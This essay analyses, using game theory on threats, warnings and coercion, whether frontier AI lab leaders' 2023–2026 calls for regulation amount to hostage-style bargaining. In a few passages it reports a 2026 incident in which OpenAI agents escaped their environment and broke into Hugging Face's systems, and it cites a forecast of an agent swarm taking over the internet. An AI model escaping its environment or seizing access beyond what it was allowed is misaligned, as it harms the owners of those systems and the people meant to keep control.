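# Frontier AI leaders' demands for regulation as hostage bargaining: the game-theoretic models and the evidence

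## The question and the terms needed to answer it

Frontier labs are the companies that train the most capable AI models, such as Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind. During 2026 the heads of all three said that this technology could do grave harm, kept building it, and asked governments for rules. Their position can be compared to hostage-taking because the party asking for a concession also controls the danger. Hostage-style bargaining means seeking a concession by controlling a threat to something the other side values and making its safety depend on their response. Whether the labs' requests fit that description matters to AI safety advocates, meaning people and groups outside company management who press for lower catastrophic risk, because extortion and sincere worry call for different responses. Game theory, the mathematical study of decisions whose results depend on what other people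 decide, provides most of the terms needed to distinguish the two.

Two remarks by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, illustrate the puzzle. In June 2025 he described OpenAI as "before anything else" a company researching superintelligence, AI far more capable than any person. That October he answered "Yes" when asked whether superintelligence was still the greatest threat to the existence of mankind. Both remarks appear in *AI Industry Leaders*, the campaign group ControlAI's collection of such statements.

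Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, has given a longer version. In the summer of 2026 a swarm of OpenAI's AI agents escaped its intended environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, warned that within 6–12 months a more capable swarm with similar faults could take over the entire internet through a network of hijacked computers, perhaps doing hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. Amodei proposed pacing, which means deliberately slowing the growth of AI capabilities, without stopping it, so that safety work can keep up. Parts of the proposal would need government support. In November Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, called a halt "both infeasible and undesirable" and outlined a law. Altman and co-founder Greg Brockman took a similar position in OpenAI's *People must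 remain in control of the future*, published on November 30. They called it "imperative to continue building smarter AI" and argued for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

Someone could believe all of this without contradiction. Amodei's stated reasons for continuing are that authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first, that the benefits are great, and that safe AI is possible. But an executive who wanted a favourable rule and found public fear useful could say the same things, so his motive cannot be determined from his words alone.

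### The parties

The labs want to earn revenue, be among the field's leaders and, by their own account, avoid a disaster. They decide which models to train and when to sell them, and they control much of what outsiders know about those models. In an essay that Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) covered in January, Amodei openly acknowledged this power. He ranked AI companies as the next tier of risk after authoritarian governments, citing their datacenters, expertise and daily contact with huge numbers of users.

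Labs are also less unified than the single players in the models. VandeHei and Allen (2026), in *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*, relayed reporting that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic think their companies' most powerful internal AI models can no longer be safely released, and that some want to stop training new ones. Nor can a chief executive simply shut a lab down. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue for a worldwide halt, write in *Workable Plans Will Involve Telling AI Companies "No"*, on the website of their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, that if Altman tried to shut OpenAI down, the company and its backer Microsoft would resist and might well replace him.

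Rival labs compete for the same customers and for the lead. If one lab holds back, its rivals determine whether the danger falls or another lab creates it instead. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reports that executives and researchers increasingly believe they cannot safely slow the race on their own.

Unlike labs, governments can make a rule that binds everybody. The US administration also wants economic growth and a lead over China. President Trump has dismissed talk of danger to humanity as a "hoax", but in July Axios' *Behind the Curtain* column reported that officials privately conceded a wholly hands-off policy was untenable. By then Washington had twice restricted or delayed access to new models. In September the labs signed a voluntary accord at the White House. In early December, VandeHei and Allen reported no new laws since then.

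The public would bear most of the harm and hopes to receive most of the benefit. People can vote and choose what to buy, but they have almost no say over any particular training run.

The remaining actors are the advocates, who want less risk but mostly control only argument, in the form of testimony, campaigns, technical evidence and endorsement. In October Jacob Coxon, an engineer who had just resigned from Anthropic, told the New York City Council that human loss of control over AI was more likely than not on the current path. *AI industry insiders voice alarms to NYC council* (Izaguirre, 2026) reported that staff from OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta spoke at the same hearing and stressed their companies' attention to safety. Coxon's resignation was a refusal in the full sense, because his labour was his to withhold. His testimony, like that of the company staff, was advice to people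 who could act.

Most advocates are usually in the second situation, where they can only recommend a response. When a lab asks Congress for a licensing law, an advocate who "refuses" has only recommended that Congress refuse. In a kidnapping, the advocate would be the family's adviser, who has neither the child nor the money. A model in which one player makes a demand and another grants or refuses it therefore describes the lab and the government, and advocates matter in it only to the extent that they can change the government's answer.

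### Threat, warning and promise

The economist Thomas Schelling drew the most important distinction here, between a threat and a warning. In *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980), a person makes a threat when he asserts that, if the other party behaves a certain way, he will do something "he would manifestly prefer not to do". A landowner who tells a trespasser "Leave or I'll shoot" is making a threat, because he would much rather not commit murder if the trespasser stays. Schelling proposed calling "Leave or I'll call the police" a warning, because the landowner would happily call them.

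Schelling showed the mechanism with a small game. One player chooses I or II, and the other then goes along or retaliates. After I, going along gives the first player 2 and the second player 1, while retaliation gives both 0. Without a prior commitment, the second player would go along, so the first player picks I. If the second player is bound in advance to retaliate against I, the first player would get 0 from I and 1 from II, and so picks II, which the second player prefers. The threat works without being carried out, but if the first player picked I anyway, the second would have to retaliate and would regret the commitment, getting 0 instead of 1.

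An AI lab would be making this kind of threat if it told Congress to grant it immunity from lawsuits or it would publish the full files of a dangerous model that it would otherwise keep private. Publishing the files would give away the lab's own product, so the plan makes sense only as a way to pressure Congress.

A warning is a statement that harm will follow for reasons that do not depend on the speaker's wish to extract something. Schelling thought warnings could benefit both sides, because they help the listener avoid an outcome that neither wants. Amodei's forecast about a swarm of agents is a warning, because its accuracy does not depend on whether Congress ever does anything for Anthropic. In testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published by openparliament.ca, AI researcher David Krueger offered a reason to take such statements at face value: fears of human extinction from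 AI go back decades, to well before OpenAI or Anthropic existed. That history shows that the companies did not invent the fear, but it does not show what they use it for.

When a lab leader says, in effect, "we will keep building unless a rule binds everyone," the statement is hard to classify because it concerns the speaker's own future conduct and can sound like a threat. By Schelling's test, it is a warning if the lab would keep building anyway, just as the landowner would call the police anyway. It is a threat if the lab would build faster or more carelessly than it otherwise wished in order to make refusal hurt. The classification therefore depends on what the lab would otherwise do, which outsiders can't observe directly. Someone who gives a warning can still be to blame. A factory owner who tells the town downstream that the plant will keep poisoning the river because doing so is profitable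 has issued a warning in this sense, and the town has every reason to be angry.

A promise commits the speaker to something the other side welcomes. It is conditional if it takes effect only when a stated condition is met, as when a neighbour offers to turn the music off at eleven if you keep the dog indoors. In AI, an example is an offer to slow down if rivals do. Amodei's September plan contains both unconditional and conditional promises. Anthropic committed unconditionally to give outside evaluators ongoing access much like an employee's, but common limits on the rate of progress would need the other companies and, in part, the government. Amodei made a commitment that is harder to classify in November, when he wrote that Anthropic believes safe AI is possible and that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". The condition is a belief inside the company, so nobody outside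 can tell when it has been met. Schelling observed that some attractive agreements fail because they work only when the parties define them in terms that someone can check.

A threat often works only when it comes with a promise. In another of Schelling's games, the victim gets 5 by defying a player who does not retaliate and 1 by defying a player who does. If the threatener would also do the harmful thing to a victim who complied, compliance yields 0, and the victim does better to defy. The victim gives in only if the threatener also makes a believable promise to hold back, which raises the value of compliance to 4. Families pay ransoms because they expect to get someone back. Similarly, a government that grants a lab's request needs some reason to think that the danger will be smaller afterwards.

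### Credibility, outside options and equilibrium

A threat, promise or refusal is credible if the speaker would still have reason to carry it out when the time came. In Schelling's example, a person threatens to blow up everyone in the room, self included, unless somebody closes the window. Nobody would believe this unless the speaker had given up the choice of whether to carry out the threat. A driver can give up the choice to stop by going too fast, and an official can hand a decision to someone with a motive to punish. A player can also attach a penalty to backing down. In one of Schelling's numerical examples, the penalty has to exceed 2 because backing down would otherwise gain the player 2.

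Schelling argued that a threat can work even if the threatener would suffer as much as the victim, or more. Someone who threatens suicide over the last slice of toast may get the toast if the other person believes that the threatener has arranged to have no way out. Labs are commonly defended on the grounds that their leaders would die in an AI catastrophe too, but this only makes a threat from them hard to believe and does not rule one out. Better evidence would be whether the lab has bound itself to do something harmful that it would rather avoid.

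According to Schelling, a promise requires an authority that can punish a breach and a means of detecting one. Embedded evaluators address detection, and Amodei described them as the key step for making pacing commitments verifiable. On punishment, VandeHei and Allen quote Amodei conceding that "the only way to ensure universal compliance is to mandate it in law." A refusal can also lack credibility, for example when a government says no to a lab but everyone expects it to give way after the first serious accident.

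How firmly a party can refuse a deal depends on its outside option, which is what it gets if there is no agreement. Negotiators often call this a BATNA, short for "best alternative to a negotiated agreement", as Voss and Raz explain in *Never Split the Difference*. A lab that fails to get a federal law keeps selling models under voluntary commitments, which is commercially comfortable but, if its leaders are right, dangerous. It could instead stop alone, but Yudkowsky and Soares argue that another company or country would then build the same thing, so one lab's exit would save nobody. Advocates who fail in Washington can turn to states and cities, as Coxon did in New York, though state and local rules would do less than a national rule to bind every lab.

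An equilibrium is a set of choices in which no player can gain by changing only its own. Schelling described a man with a gun and six bullets holding up twenty others. The twenty can overpower him together, but anyone who charges alone gets shot, so each one's best choice is to stand still as long as the others do. Their obedience is an equilibrium even though all of them would prefer a different result. An equilibrium need not be good or the only one possible. If enough of the twenty can visibly commit to charging together, the gunman's best choice becomes surrender.

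Many people see the AI race in these terms. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in September that America could not pause "because the Chinese won't pause" (Axios), implying that no country gains by stopping alone. Katja Grace, who works on AI forecasting, doubts in *An easy coordination problem?* (2026) that the race is so hard to escape. She points out that four of the people apparently giving in to the arms race themselves say that AI poses a huge and imminent risk, whereas rivals are usually pictured as unable to agree on what they fear.

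### Having leverage and using it

Chris Voss, a former FBI hostage negotiator and co-author of *Never Split the Difference*, divides bargaining leverage into positive, negative and normative kinds. According to the book-summary publisher Shortform, he defines leverage in general as the power to inflict loss or withhold gain. Positive leverage is the ability to provide or withhold what the other side wants. Negative leverage is the ability to make the other side worse off. Margin Notes, another summary of the book, links the force of negative leverage to loss aversion, people's tendency to feel a loss more keenly than an equal gain. Normative leverage is the ability to hold the other side to the standards it has said it believes in.

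Frontier labs have a good deal of the first two kinds of leverage. They can offer a government economic growth and help with cyber defence, and their products could also do it great damage. Advocates have little of either and must rely on the third, normative leverage. Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, used it when he contrasted the companies' public warnings with OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states.

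Negative leverage comes from a party's position, so a party can have it without wanting it or mentioning it. An airline pilot could kill every passenger on board, but nobody calls it extortion when pilots ask for a longer runway, since they would fly just as carefully if the airport refused. The request would become extortion if a pilot made the landing depend on the answer. Frontier labs resemble the pilot, except that most of the people they put at risk never agreed to it. *Bargaining with Consequences* (Kirgis, 2014), a legal study, likewise treats leverage as power "rooted in consequences" and asks separately when its use becomes coercion. *The 3 Laws of Leverage* (2019), from Voss's firm, The Black Swan Group, cautions that a counterpart who gets even a hint that someone is using leverage will often wreck the deal. Labs with a sincere warning thus have a reason to keep it separate from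 anything they want for themselves, and listeners who notice the two together have some reason for suspicion.

### What the label changes

A simple subtraction shows what is at stake in the choice of word. The safety gained by granting a request is

P(catastrophe if refused) − P(catastrophe if granted).

Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic (the work of making AI systems pursue what their makers intend), has put the chance that AI kills all humans within a decade above 10%. Suppose an auditing law would lower that chance from 10% to 7%. People who hear the request for the law as blackmail, and oppose it on the principle that one never pays blackmailers, give up that reduction. Their refusal does not reduce the danger either, because nobody created the danger to extract concessions.

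The opposite reasoning applies to a real threat, because the threatener created the gap between the two probabilities and can create it again after the demand is met. A threatener who expects a firm refusal may have no reason to make the threat, so refusing can itself remove the harm. People who mistake such a threat for a warning may grant an exemption or a subsidy, then find that the risk is still 10% and that a second demand is coming.

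A true warning can also come with a bad remedy. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of advisers on science and technology, called Amodei's November plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules shaped to serve the firms they are supposed to restrain. He argued that large labs can absorb the fixed costs of compliance while makers of small custom models cannot. The timing of the warnings has also drawn suspicion. ABC News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) noted in September that the companies were presenting themselves as cautious leaders just as they needed capital ahead of stock market listings. Sacks could be right about the costs even if Amodei is right about the swarm. The subtraction has to be done separately for an audit requirement, an exemption from state law and a restraint on rivals, even when one executive asks for all three in the same essay.

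## What lab leaders have asked for, in their own documents

Lab leaders have asked for three kinds of things: restraints on their own lab, such as outside evaluators working inside its offices; restraints on rivals, such as export controls that keep advanced chips from Chinese labs; and privileges for their own lab, such as relief from antitrust law or state regulation. Some requests fall into both of the first two groups, because a rule that binds every frontier lab restrains the leader's own lab along with its rivals. A hostage-taker normally demands something for himself, so requests for restraints on the leader's own lab fit the hostage model less well than requests for privileges.

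### From licensing to the race with China

In May 2023 Altman told a US Senate Judiciary subcommittee that AI could go badly wrong, and suggested a federal agency with the power to license the most capable models and revoke those licences. In July Amodei warned senators that within two or three years AI might let many more people carry out biological attacks. He recommended testing and auditing new models and tightening security for the chip supply chain. Both asked for rules that would bind their own companies, and neither named a consequence if Congress declined. Congress passed no such law, and both companies kept building AI models. Amodei still links to his testimony as an example of pressing for regulation despite accusations of hype or regulatory capture.

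By March 2025, when the White House was collecting proposals for an AI action plan, the companies had put China at the centre of their requests. OpenAI asked for export controls, a legal right to train on copyrighted material, and relief from state AI laws in return for voluntary cooperation with the federal government. OpenAI wrote that the race for AI was effectively over if Chinese developers could use any data they liked and American companies could not. By Schelling's test this is a warning, because China's developers, not OpenAI, would cause the harm. But OpenAI tied the warning directly to a benefit for itself, which gives a listener reason to check it.

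Anthropic's requests that month had a similar theme but offered less benefit to Anthropic alone. Semafor reported that the company wanted stronger chip export controls, which put it at odds with Microsoft and Nvidia, and quoted its view that the country "must take decisive action to maintain technological leadership". Anthropic also wanted a large expansion of energy supply, which would help every American lab.

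### Summer 2026: binding rules and an option to slow down

On June 2, 2026, OpenAI published a blueprint for a federal framework. Fatima Faisal Khan (2026), of the Institute for Security and Technology, notes that it came out a day after a White House executive order on advanced AI and in the same week that Altman met congressional leaders. The blueprint's first element was "reverse federalism," which would write recent and pending state laws into federal law.

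Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* followed on June 4, according to Scientific American. It covers recursive self-improvement, in which an AI system designs and builds its own successor without human help. Anthropic had not reached that point, but by May its model Claude was writing more than 80% of the code added to the company's codebase. The typical engineer was merging eight times as much code a day as in 2024, though Anthropic says this almost certainly overstates the productivity gain. Anthropic feared that rare faults in today's models would compound as models built their successors, until people lost control. Any frontier lab could cause this. Anthropic added that a slowdown could leave everyone less safe if it only let the least cautious developers catch up.

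Anthropic wanted the option to slow or temporarily pause frontier development, and a way to check that other developers had done the same. It offered to do some of the research itself. This is a weak demand by the standards of hostage-taking, since Anthropic asked governments for very little that would benefit the company.

Amodei asked for much more in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, published later that month. He explained that Anthropic had previously backed only transparency laws (SB 53 in California, RAISE in New York and SB 315 in Illinois), partly because early rules risked targeting the wrong dangers. Under the company's own voluntary safety policy, he wrote, requirements that turned out to matter very little could take up 95% of the compliance effort. He changed his mind because of Claude Mythos Preview, a model whose skill at finding software flaws showed that AI could disrupt finance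 and critical infrastructure. He expected biological risks to follow soon, and serious risks from AI acting on its own perhaps not long afterwards. He also worried about seizures of power, and wrote that AI could not safely be left entirely to either governments or companies.

Altman's comment on a podcast in July was more tentative, neither a request nor a promise. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) quotes him as saying that "we may have to pace the rate of AI development" so that society had time to harden itself against new capabilities.

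On July 28, employees of several labs published the statement *Pacing the Frontier*. Fist and Khan, who work on technology policy at the Institute for Progress, write that the signatories wanted the government to support international work on methods and rules that would let people "deliberately pace the frontier" as AI development becomes automated. The signatories asked for the ability to slow development but left open when it should be used. Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that they included senior executives, so the statement was partly a request by lab leaders and partly pressure on them.

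The number of signatures grew quickly. The GitHub user akrolsmir (2026), in *Pacing the Frontier*, copied the list on the first day, when it had 1,134 signatories, 267 of them anonymous. Nolan reported more than 1,200 a day later, and by August 2 the programmer Simon Willison was giving the figure as 1,324. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, relayed an early breakdown by company:

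| Company | Signatures | Staff, from LinkedIn | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 5,567 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 10,473 | 3.3% |
| Google and Google DeepMind | 199 | 10,219 | 1.9% |

About 4% of the three workforces had signed within hours. That is too few to show what most staff think, and it includes only people willing to sign at once. But the official OpenAI and Anthropic accounts posted messages in support, so the two companies were at least willing to be publicly associated with the request.

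### Autumn 2026: pacing, the Accord and a draft law

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published on September 12, Amodei warned of loss of control, misuse for cyberattacks and bioterrorism, and serious economic disruption. He wrote that AI had advanced drastically faster since roughly the summer because it was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI. He also cited the escape of OpenAI's agents that summer. He thought every frontier company should treat the escape as its own failure, which implies that Anthropic could also cause such harms.

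Amodei thought the 2023 calls for a pause had made little sense because researchers couldn't learn much about the dangers from the weak models of the time, but that there was now plenty to study. If slowing down gave alignment researchers even an extra year or two before models reached critical capabilities, he argued, they could greatly reduce the risk. His plan had three steps: embed evaluators in each company, coordinate among companies in democratic countries, and try to coordinate with authoritarian governments.

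Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, reported favourable responses to the plan from Altman and from Elon Musk, whose company SpaceX owns the lab xAI. ABC News' *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (2026) described Altman and Amodei as agreeing that development needed to slow. The newsletter writer Michael Parekh (2026), in *AI: Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'*, reported that Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, and Satya Nadella, the head of Microsoft, also agreed within hours, while Jensen Huang of the chipmaker Nvidia dissented. Because the plan's three steps differ greatly in difficulty, agreeing to it as a whole commits a leader to little.

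The White House Accord on Super Intelligence, signed on September 29, was more specific. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the signatories as President Trump and the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies agreed to monitor their models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, including for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and to stop models from breaking into systems in unintended ways. An internal team would check those controls, an outside auditor would assess them, and an independent board committee would oversee the rest.

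The companies received no formal concession in return. Trump called the Accord morally binding and said AI firms should police themselves. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summed up its terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." A company that feared binding rules might count their absence as a benefit. The signatories accept in the text that codifying the measures in law may eventually make sense, and they commit to the measures whether or not that happens.

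On November 30 Amodei published Part 2 of his essay, which outlined a federal law based on risk assessments, testing, embedded evaluators, a speed limit on AI that improves AI, and pacing. The same day Altman and Brockman argued for OpenAI that there should be a limit on how far superintelligence surpasses people. Anthropic and OpenAI were now both asking for some restraint on capability itself, which neither had asked for in its 2025 submission.

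The table sets out these requests together with the consequence, if any, that each speaker attached to a refusal.

| Document | Harm named | Who would cause it | What the speaker wants | If refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Altman and Amodei to the Senate, 2023 | AI going badly wrong; biological attacks | Developers by mistake; malicious users | Licensing; testing and audits | Nothing stated |
| OpenAI to the White House, March 2025 | Loss of the US lead | China's developers | Relief from state laws; training on copyrighted work; export controls | China wins the race; no act by OpenAI |
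| Anthropic, March 2025 (Semafor) | Loss of the US lead | China | Stronger export controls; more energy | None reported |
| OpenAI and Altman, June–July 2026 (Khan; Axios) | Society unready for new capabilities | AI developers, OpenAI included | Federal versions of state laws; perhaps pacing | None reported |
| *When AI builds itself*, June 2026 (Anthropic) | Loss of control | Self-improving models; incautious labs | An option to slow or pause that others can verify | Would expect to slow if others did |
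| *Policy on the AI Exponential*, June 2026 (Amodei) | Cyber and biological attacks; loss of control; seizure of power | Attackers; AI systems; states; companies | Mandatory tests; power to block releases; export controls | Nothing stated |
| *Pacing the Frontier*, July 2026 (Fist and Khan) | Automated AI development moving too fast | Frontier labs | Tools for slowing down | None reported |
| *We Must Pace the Frontier*, September 2026 (Amodei) | Loss of control; misuse; economic disruption | Any frontier lab; attackers | Evaluators everywhere; joint limits on progress | Anthropic admits evaluators anyway |
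| White House Accord, September 2026 (Mascellino) | Cyber, biological and chemical risks; unintended hacking | The signatories' own models | No formal concession | Commitments stand without a law |
| Part 2, November 2026 (Amodei) | Loss of control; misuse | Careless developers; attackers; authoritarian states | A five-part federal law | Keeps building, unless safe AI looks impossible |
| Altman and Brockman, November 2026 | People losing control | AI far more capable than people | Limits on superintelligence relative to people | Keeps building |

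### Restraints on the speaker

The clearest case is the embedded evaluators in Amodei's September plan. Outsiders from a group such as METR, which tests AI models for dangerous abilities, would verify that each company followed its own safety practices, report incidents, and examine the training process as well as finished models. Amodei compares them to the supervisors whom regulators sometimes place inside banks. Anthropic asked governments to require the same of other frontier companies, and Amodei wrote that it had begun working with its own evaluators by November. Advocates who opposed the legal requirement as a ransom payment would therefore mainly spare Anthropic's competitors.

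The government's proposed power over models grew between June and November. In June Amodei proposed a system based on the Federal Aviation Administration, which certifies aircraft. Qualified third parties would test every model above a computing-power threshold in four areas: cyber risk, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other three. The government could block the deployment of any model that posed an unacceptable risk. Amodei wanted this power limited to those four areas, with protections against political favouritism.

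By November he wanted the government to be able to block training and internal use as well, according to passages quoted in *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026). This is a much heavier restraint. A lab can use an unreleased model to help build the next one, so a rule that applies only at release may come too late to prevent the danger described in *When AI builds itself*.

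Under the speed limit, a company that trained a significantly more capable model would have to wait before using it to improve future models. The wait might be 60 to 90 days at first, and a qualified agency could lengthen it substantially. Lifland, who forecasts AI progress at the AI Futures Project, estimated that such a rule, adopted in January 2027 and applied to every improvement, would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months. He supports the idea and wants a longer wait. His estimate is uncertain, but it suggests that a lab could tolerate this restraint fairly easily.

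Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, quotes Anthropic's commitment to adopt "as an experiment, a short waiting period" of 14 days, and considers it woefully inadequate. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reports that Anthropic also postponed the initial training of its next model. Both steps show that Anthropic did not make all restraint conditional on a law.

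A restraint on every competitor can also benefit whoever is ahead. Amodei wrote that coordinated pacing would give labs time "without sacrificing commercial advantage or the United States' lead". Karpf observed that Anthropic was winning the race when its chief executive proposed slowing it. The leader does benefit, so these requests are less of a sacrifice than they first appear. But asking for an evaluator or a power to block training is still not demanding a ransom, because the public gets the same protection whichever company is ahead.

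### Restraints on rivals

Anthropic has repeatedly asked for export controls in its documents since 2025. In June 2026 Amodei called for wider and tighter limits on sales of advanced chips and chipmaking equipment to China. He proposed that democracies form a coalition, share the supply chain among themselves and deny it to adversaries. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, says that Part 2 backed three measures, known as MATCH, AI Overwatch and Chip Security.

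Amodei's stated reason is that authoritarian governments could use powerful AI for military dominance and permanent repression. Anthropic made the same case in a paper on two scenarios for 2028, arguing that democracies already had a large lead in computing power and mostly needed to avoid squandering it. In these texts the danger comes from someone other than the speaker. Anthropic would gain if Chinese labs had fewer chips, but it doesn't control what those labs do, so it has no hostage to trade for the concession. The request resembles ordinary lobbying about a foreign competitor, and an advocate can judge it by whether the controls make a catastrophe less likely.

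That question is hard because the September plan also requires China's cooperation. In Part 2 Amodei restated the third step as pursuing coordination with China on safety while "holding the line on export controls". If China's government sees the controls as an attempt to keep it weak, it may be less willing to slow down. But a larger American lead would let the United States slow down for longer without China overtaking it. Lifland thinks that lead is far too short for the years of slowdown he considers necessary, so he gives an international agreement more weight than Amodei does.

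In July 2026 Anthropic did not join an industry statement defending open-weight models, whose files anyone can download and run, and published its own position instead. Willison quotes Amodei saying that Anthropic "has never advocated for a ban on open-weights models" and calling for "a crack down on industrial-scale distillation operations". Distillation means training a model on a stronger model's outputs. It lets competitors approach Anthropic's performance at lower cost, so the company has a commercial interest in stopping it.

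### Privileges for the speaker

Daniel Hanley and Arnav Rao regard the pacing campaign as a bid for an antitrust exemption. The subtitle of their article, Hanley and Rao (2026), in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*, describes that bid as a "ruse". The September text gives their view some support. In it, Amodei wrote that "some forms of coordination that would be impactful for pacing are legally challenging" and would need government support. Antitrust law is the natural obstacle, because it forbids competitors to agree to hold back their products, whatever their motive.

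How much antitrust relief the labs need depends on who sets the pace. If the labs decide together how fast to improve their models, they need some form of permission. If Congress or an agency decides, each company can obey without making an agreement with a rival. In November, Amodei restated the second step as democratic governments and industry governing the pace together, and the law he outlined would leave the power to block models with the government. That version needs much less antitrust relief, perhaps none. Some coordination is already going ahead, since the Accord's signatories agreed to meet regularly to set safety standards.

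The two companies started far apart on state law. OpenAI's 2025 submission asked for relief from state rules when no federal law existed to replace them. Its 2026 blueprint would at least carry the content of state laws into a federal one. Whether this is a privilege depends on whether states could still go further, since a federal law that copied current state laws and blocked new ones would protect the companies from stricter rules. In a passage from Part 2 that Mowshowitz quotes, Amodei argues that federal law should be mainly a floor and that "states should be free to go further in most areas". The word "most" leaves narrow room for federal law to override state law.

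Amodei also opposed a limit on liability, which companies often seek in return for accepting regulation. "Simply complying with AI legislation should not protect AI companies from liability," he wrote, and he wanted existing negligence rules to stay as strong as they are. An advocate can therefore support the five-part law on its merits and hold Anthropic to this position if its lobbyists later ask for something different.

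The law would also spare smaller firms. Parekh notes that it would apply only to companies at or near the frontier, and the June testing proposal had a computing-power threshold. This weakens Sacks's objection that makers of small custom models could not afford to comply, although Congress could write a law that differs from Amodei's outline.

### What they say about stopping

No executive in these documents makes an explicit hostage demand, saying that his company will do harm unless it gets a concession. Altman came closer than anything in these documents when he said in 2023 that OpenAI might leave the European Union if it could not comply with the planned AI law, but he was threatening to withdraw a product.

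Anthropic's June 2026 promise to pause was conditional, and it was worded as an expectation, which is weaker than a commitment. Once verification systems existed, the company wrote, "we expect that we would slow down or temporarily pause, if other developers" near the frontier verifiably did the same. Anthropic also said that a credible pause must specify what triggers it, what lifts it and who adjudicates, but it left all three for later discussion. It ruled out little, but it saw little value in pausing alone, which it said "accomplishes much less" because it would mostly change which lab was in front.

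Amodei was firmer in the autumn. In September he wrote that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress". In November he wrote that "stopping or pausing AI development is both infeasible and undesirable", and added in a parenthesis that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop".

In June Anthropic wanted the world to have the option of a temporary pause, but by November its chief executive was calling a pause undesirable. These statements are hard to reconcile, though they don't contradict each other outright, because someone could want the option of a pause and hope never to use it. Still, a government that began building the verification systems could reasonably ask whether the June promise still held.

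The first stopping condition depends on how other developers behave, so a government could help to meet it with inspections or a treaty. The second would be met only if Anthropic changed its mind about whether safe AI is possible. The company does not offer in either case to stop in exchange for an exemption, a subsidy or a restraint on a competitor.

The remaining support for the hostage reading is that the labs will keep building if Congress refuses everything they ask for. This puts pressure on Congress whether or not anyone intends it to. The history since 2023 suggests that the labs did not start building in order to apply that pressure. Congress never created the licensing agency Altman asked for, and neither company has presented its later models as a response to that inaction.

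## Formal models of hostage-taking and when to concede

A lab that will keep building whatever Congress does puts Congress under pressure, and so does a kidnapper. Economists, philosophers and military strategists have modelled kidnapping, blackmail and terrorism closely enough to show how far the resemblance goes. A request counts as hostage-style bargaining only if it meets four conditions:

1. The speaker controls the harm.
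2. Whether the harm happens depends on whether the other side refuses.
3. The speaker would not do the harmful act apart from the bargaining.
4. The concession benefits the speaker at the other side's cost.

An armed robber holding a bank clerk meets all four. A factory owner who poisons a river for profit controls the harm, but he would pollute even if the town had nothing to offer him, so he isn't holding the river hostage.

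The AI Alignment Forum post *extortion and trade negotiations* gives a similar test by ranking outcomes. The extorter chooses whether to make a threat. If threatened, the victim surrenders or resists, and if the victim resists, the extorter carries out the threat or drops it. For this to be extortion, surrender must be the extorter's best outcome and must leave the victim worse off than if there had been no threat. Carrying out the threat must hurt both of them. In ordinary haggling, by contrast, each side threatens only to walk away, which leaves the other no worse off than before they met. A lab that profits from building fails this test in one respect, because continuing to build does not hurt it in the short run.

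The legal theorist Mitchell Berman looks instead at whether the threatened act is itself permissible. He calls it bargaining to threaten what one may do anyway, and extortion to threaten what one may not do. Bargaining is ordinarily permissible and extortion ordinarily isn't, though he allows for exceptions such as nuclear deterrence, where a threat may be permissible although the act would not be. Altman's 2023 remark that OpenAI might leave the European Union was bargaining in this sense, since a company may stop selling its product. Training a dangerous model is harder to classify, because the law mostly permits it but many advocates think it shouldn't.

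### Worse than what?

Whether a proposal threatens someone depends on what would have happened without it. The philosopher Robert Nozick made this comparison central to his essay "Coercion" (1969). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coercion* explains that Nozick thought one person coerces another by believably claiming that he will bring about a bad consequence if the other takes some action, so that the other refrains partly for that reason. An offer has the same logical form. A robber who says "your money or your life" is making a threat, but the same words might fairly describe a drug company's offer to sell a life-saving drug.

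Whether a proposal is a threat or an offer depends on how the outcome the recipient likes less compares with a baseline, such as what normally happens. A robber who demands a woman's purse is making a threat, because she gets hurt if she refuses, which is worse than a normal walk home. A salesman proposing a holiday package is making an offer, because a customer who declines has no holiday, as on most days.

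Nozick called the baseline the "normal or natural or expected course of events". These words can mean what usually happens or what ought to happen. In his best-known example, a slave owner who regularly beats a slave proposes to skip the beating if the slave does a certain task. This is an offer compared with what usually happens, but a threat compared with how anyone ought to treat another person. Nozick's solution was to use whichever baseline the recipient prefers, and the slave would prefer the one without beatings.

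Whether a lab's request for a law counts as a threat also depends on the baseline. Suppose the chance of a catastrophe is 12% if Congress refuses. If the labs would have kept building anyway, the public already faced that risk, and the refusal makes nobody worse off than expected. But most people would say that a company ought not to expose them to such a risk without their consent. By that standard, the labs look more like the slave owner, and by Nozick's rule they are making a threat.

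Advocates can use the baseline of what usually happens to predict what a refusal would accomplish. The slave who turns down the task, for example, gets beaten as before, however unjust that is. The baseline of what ought to happen helps them judge who is to blame and who should pay for the remedy. An advocate can believe that the labs have no right to impose the risk and still support a law the labs asked for, if it reduces the risk.

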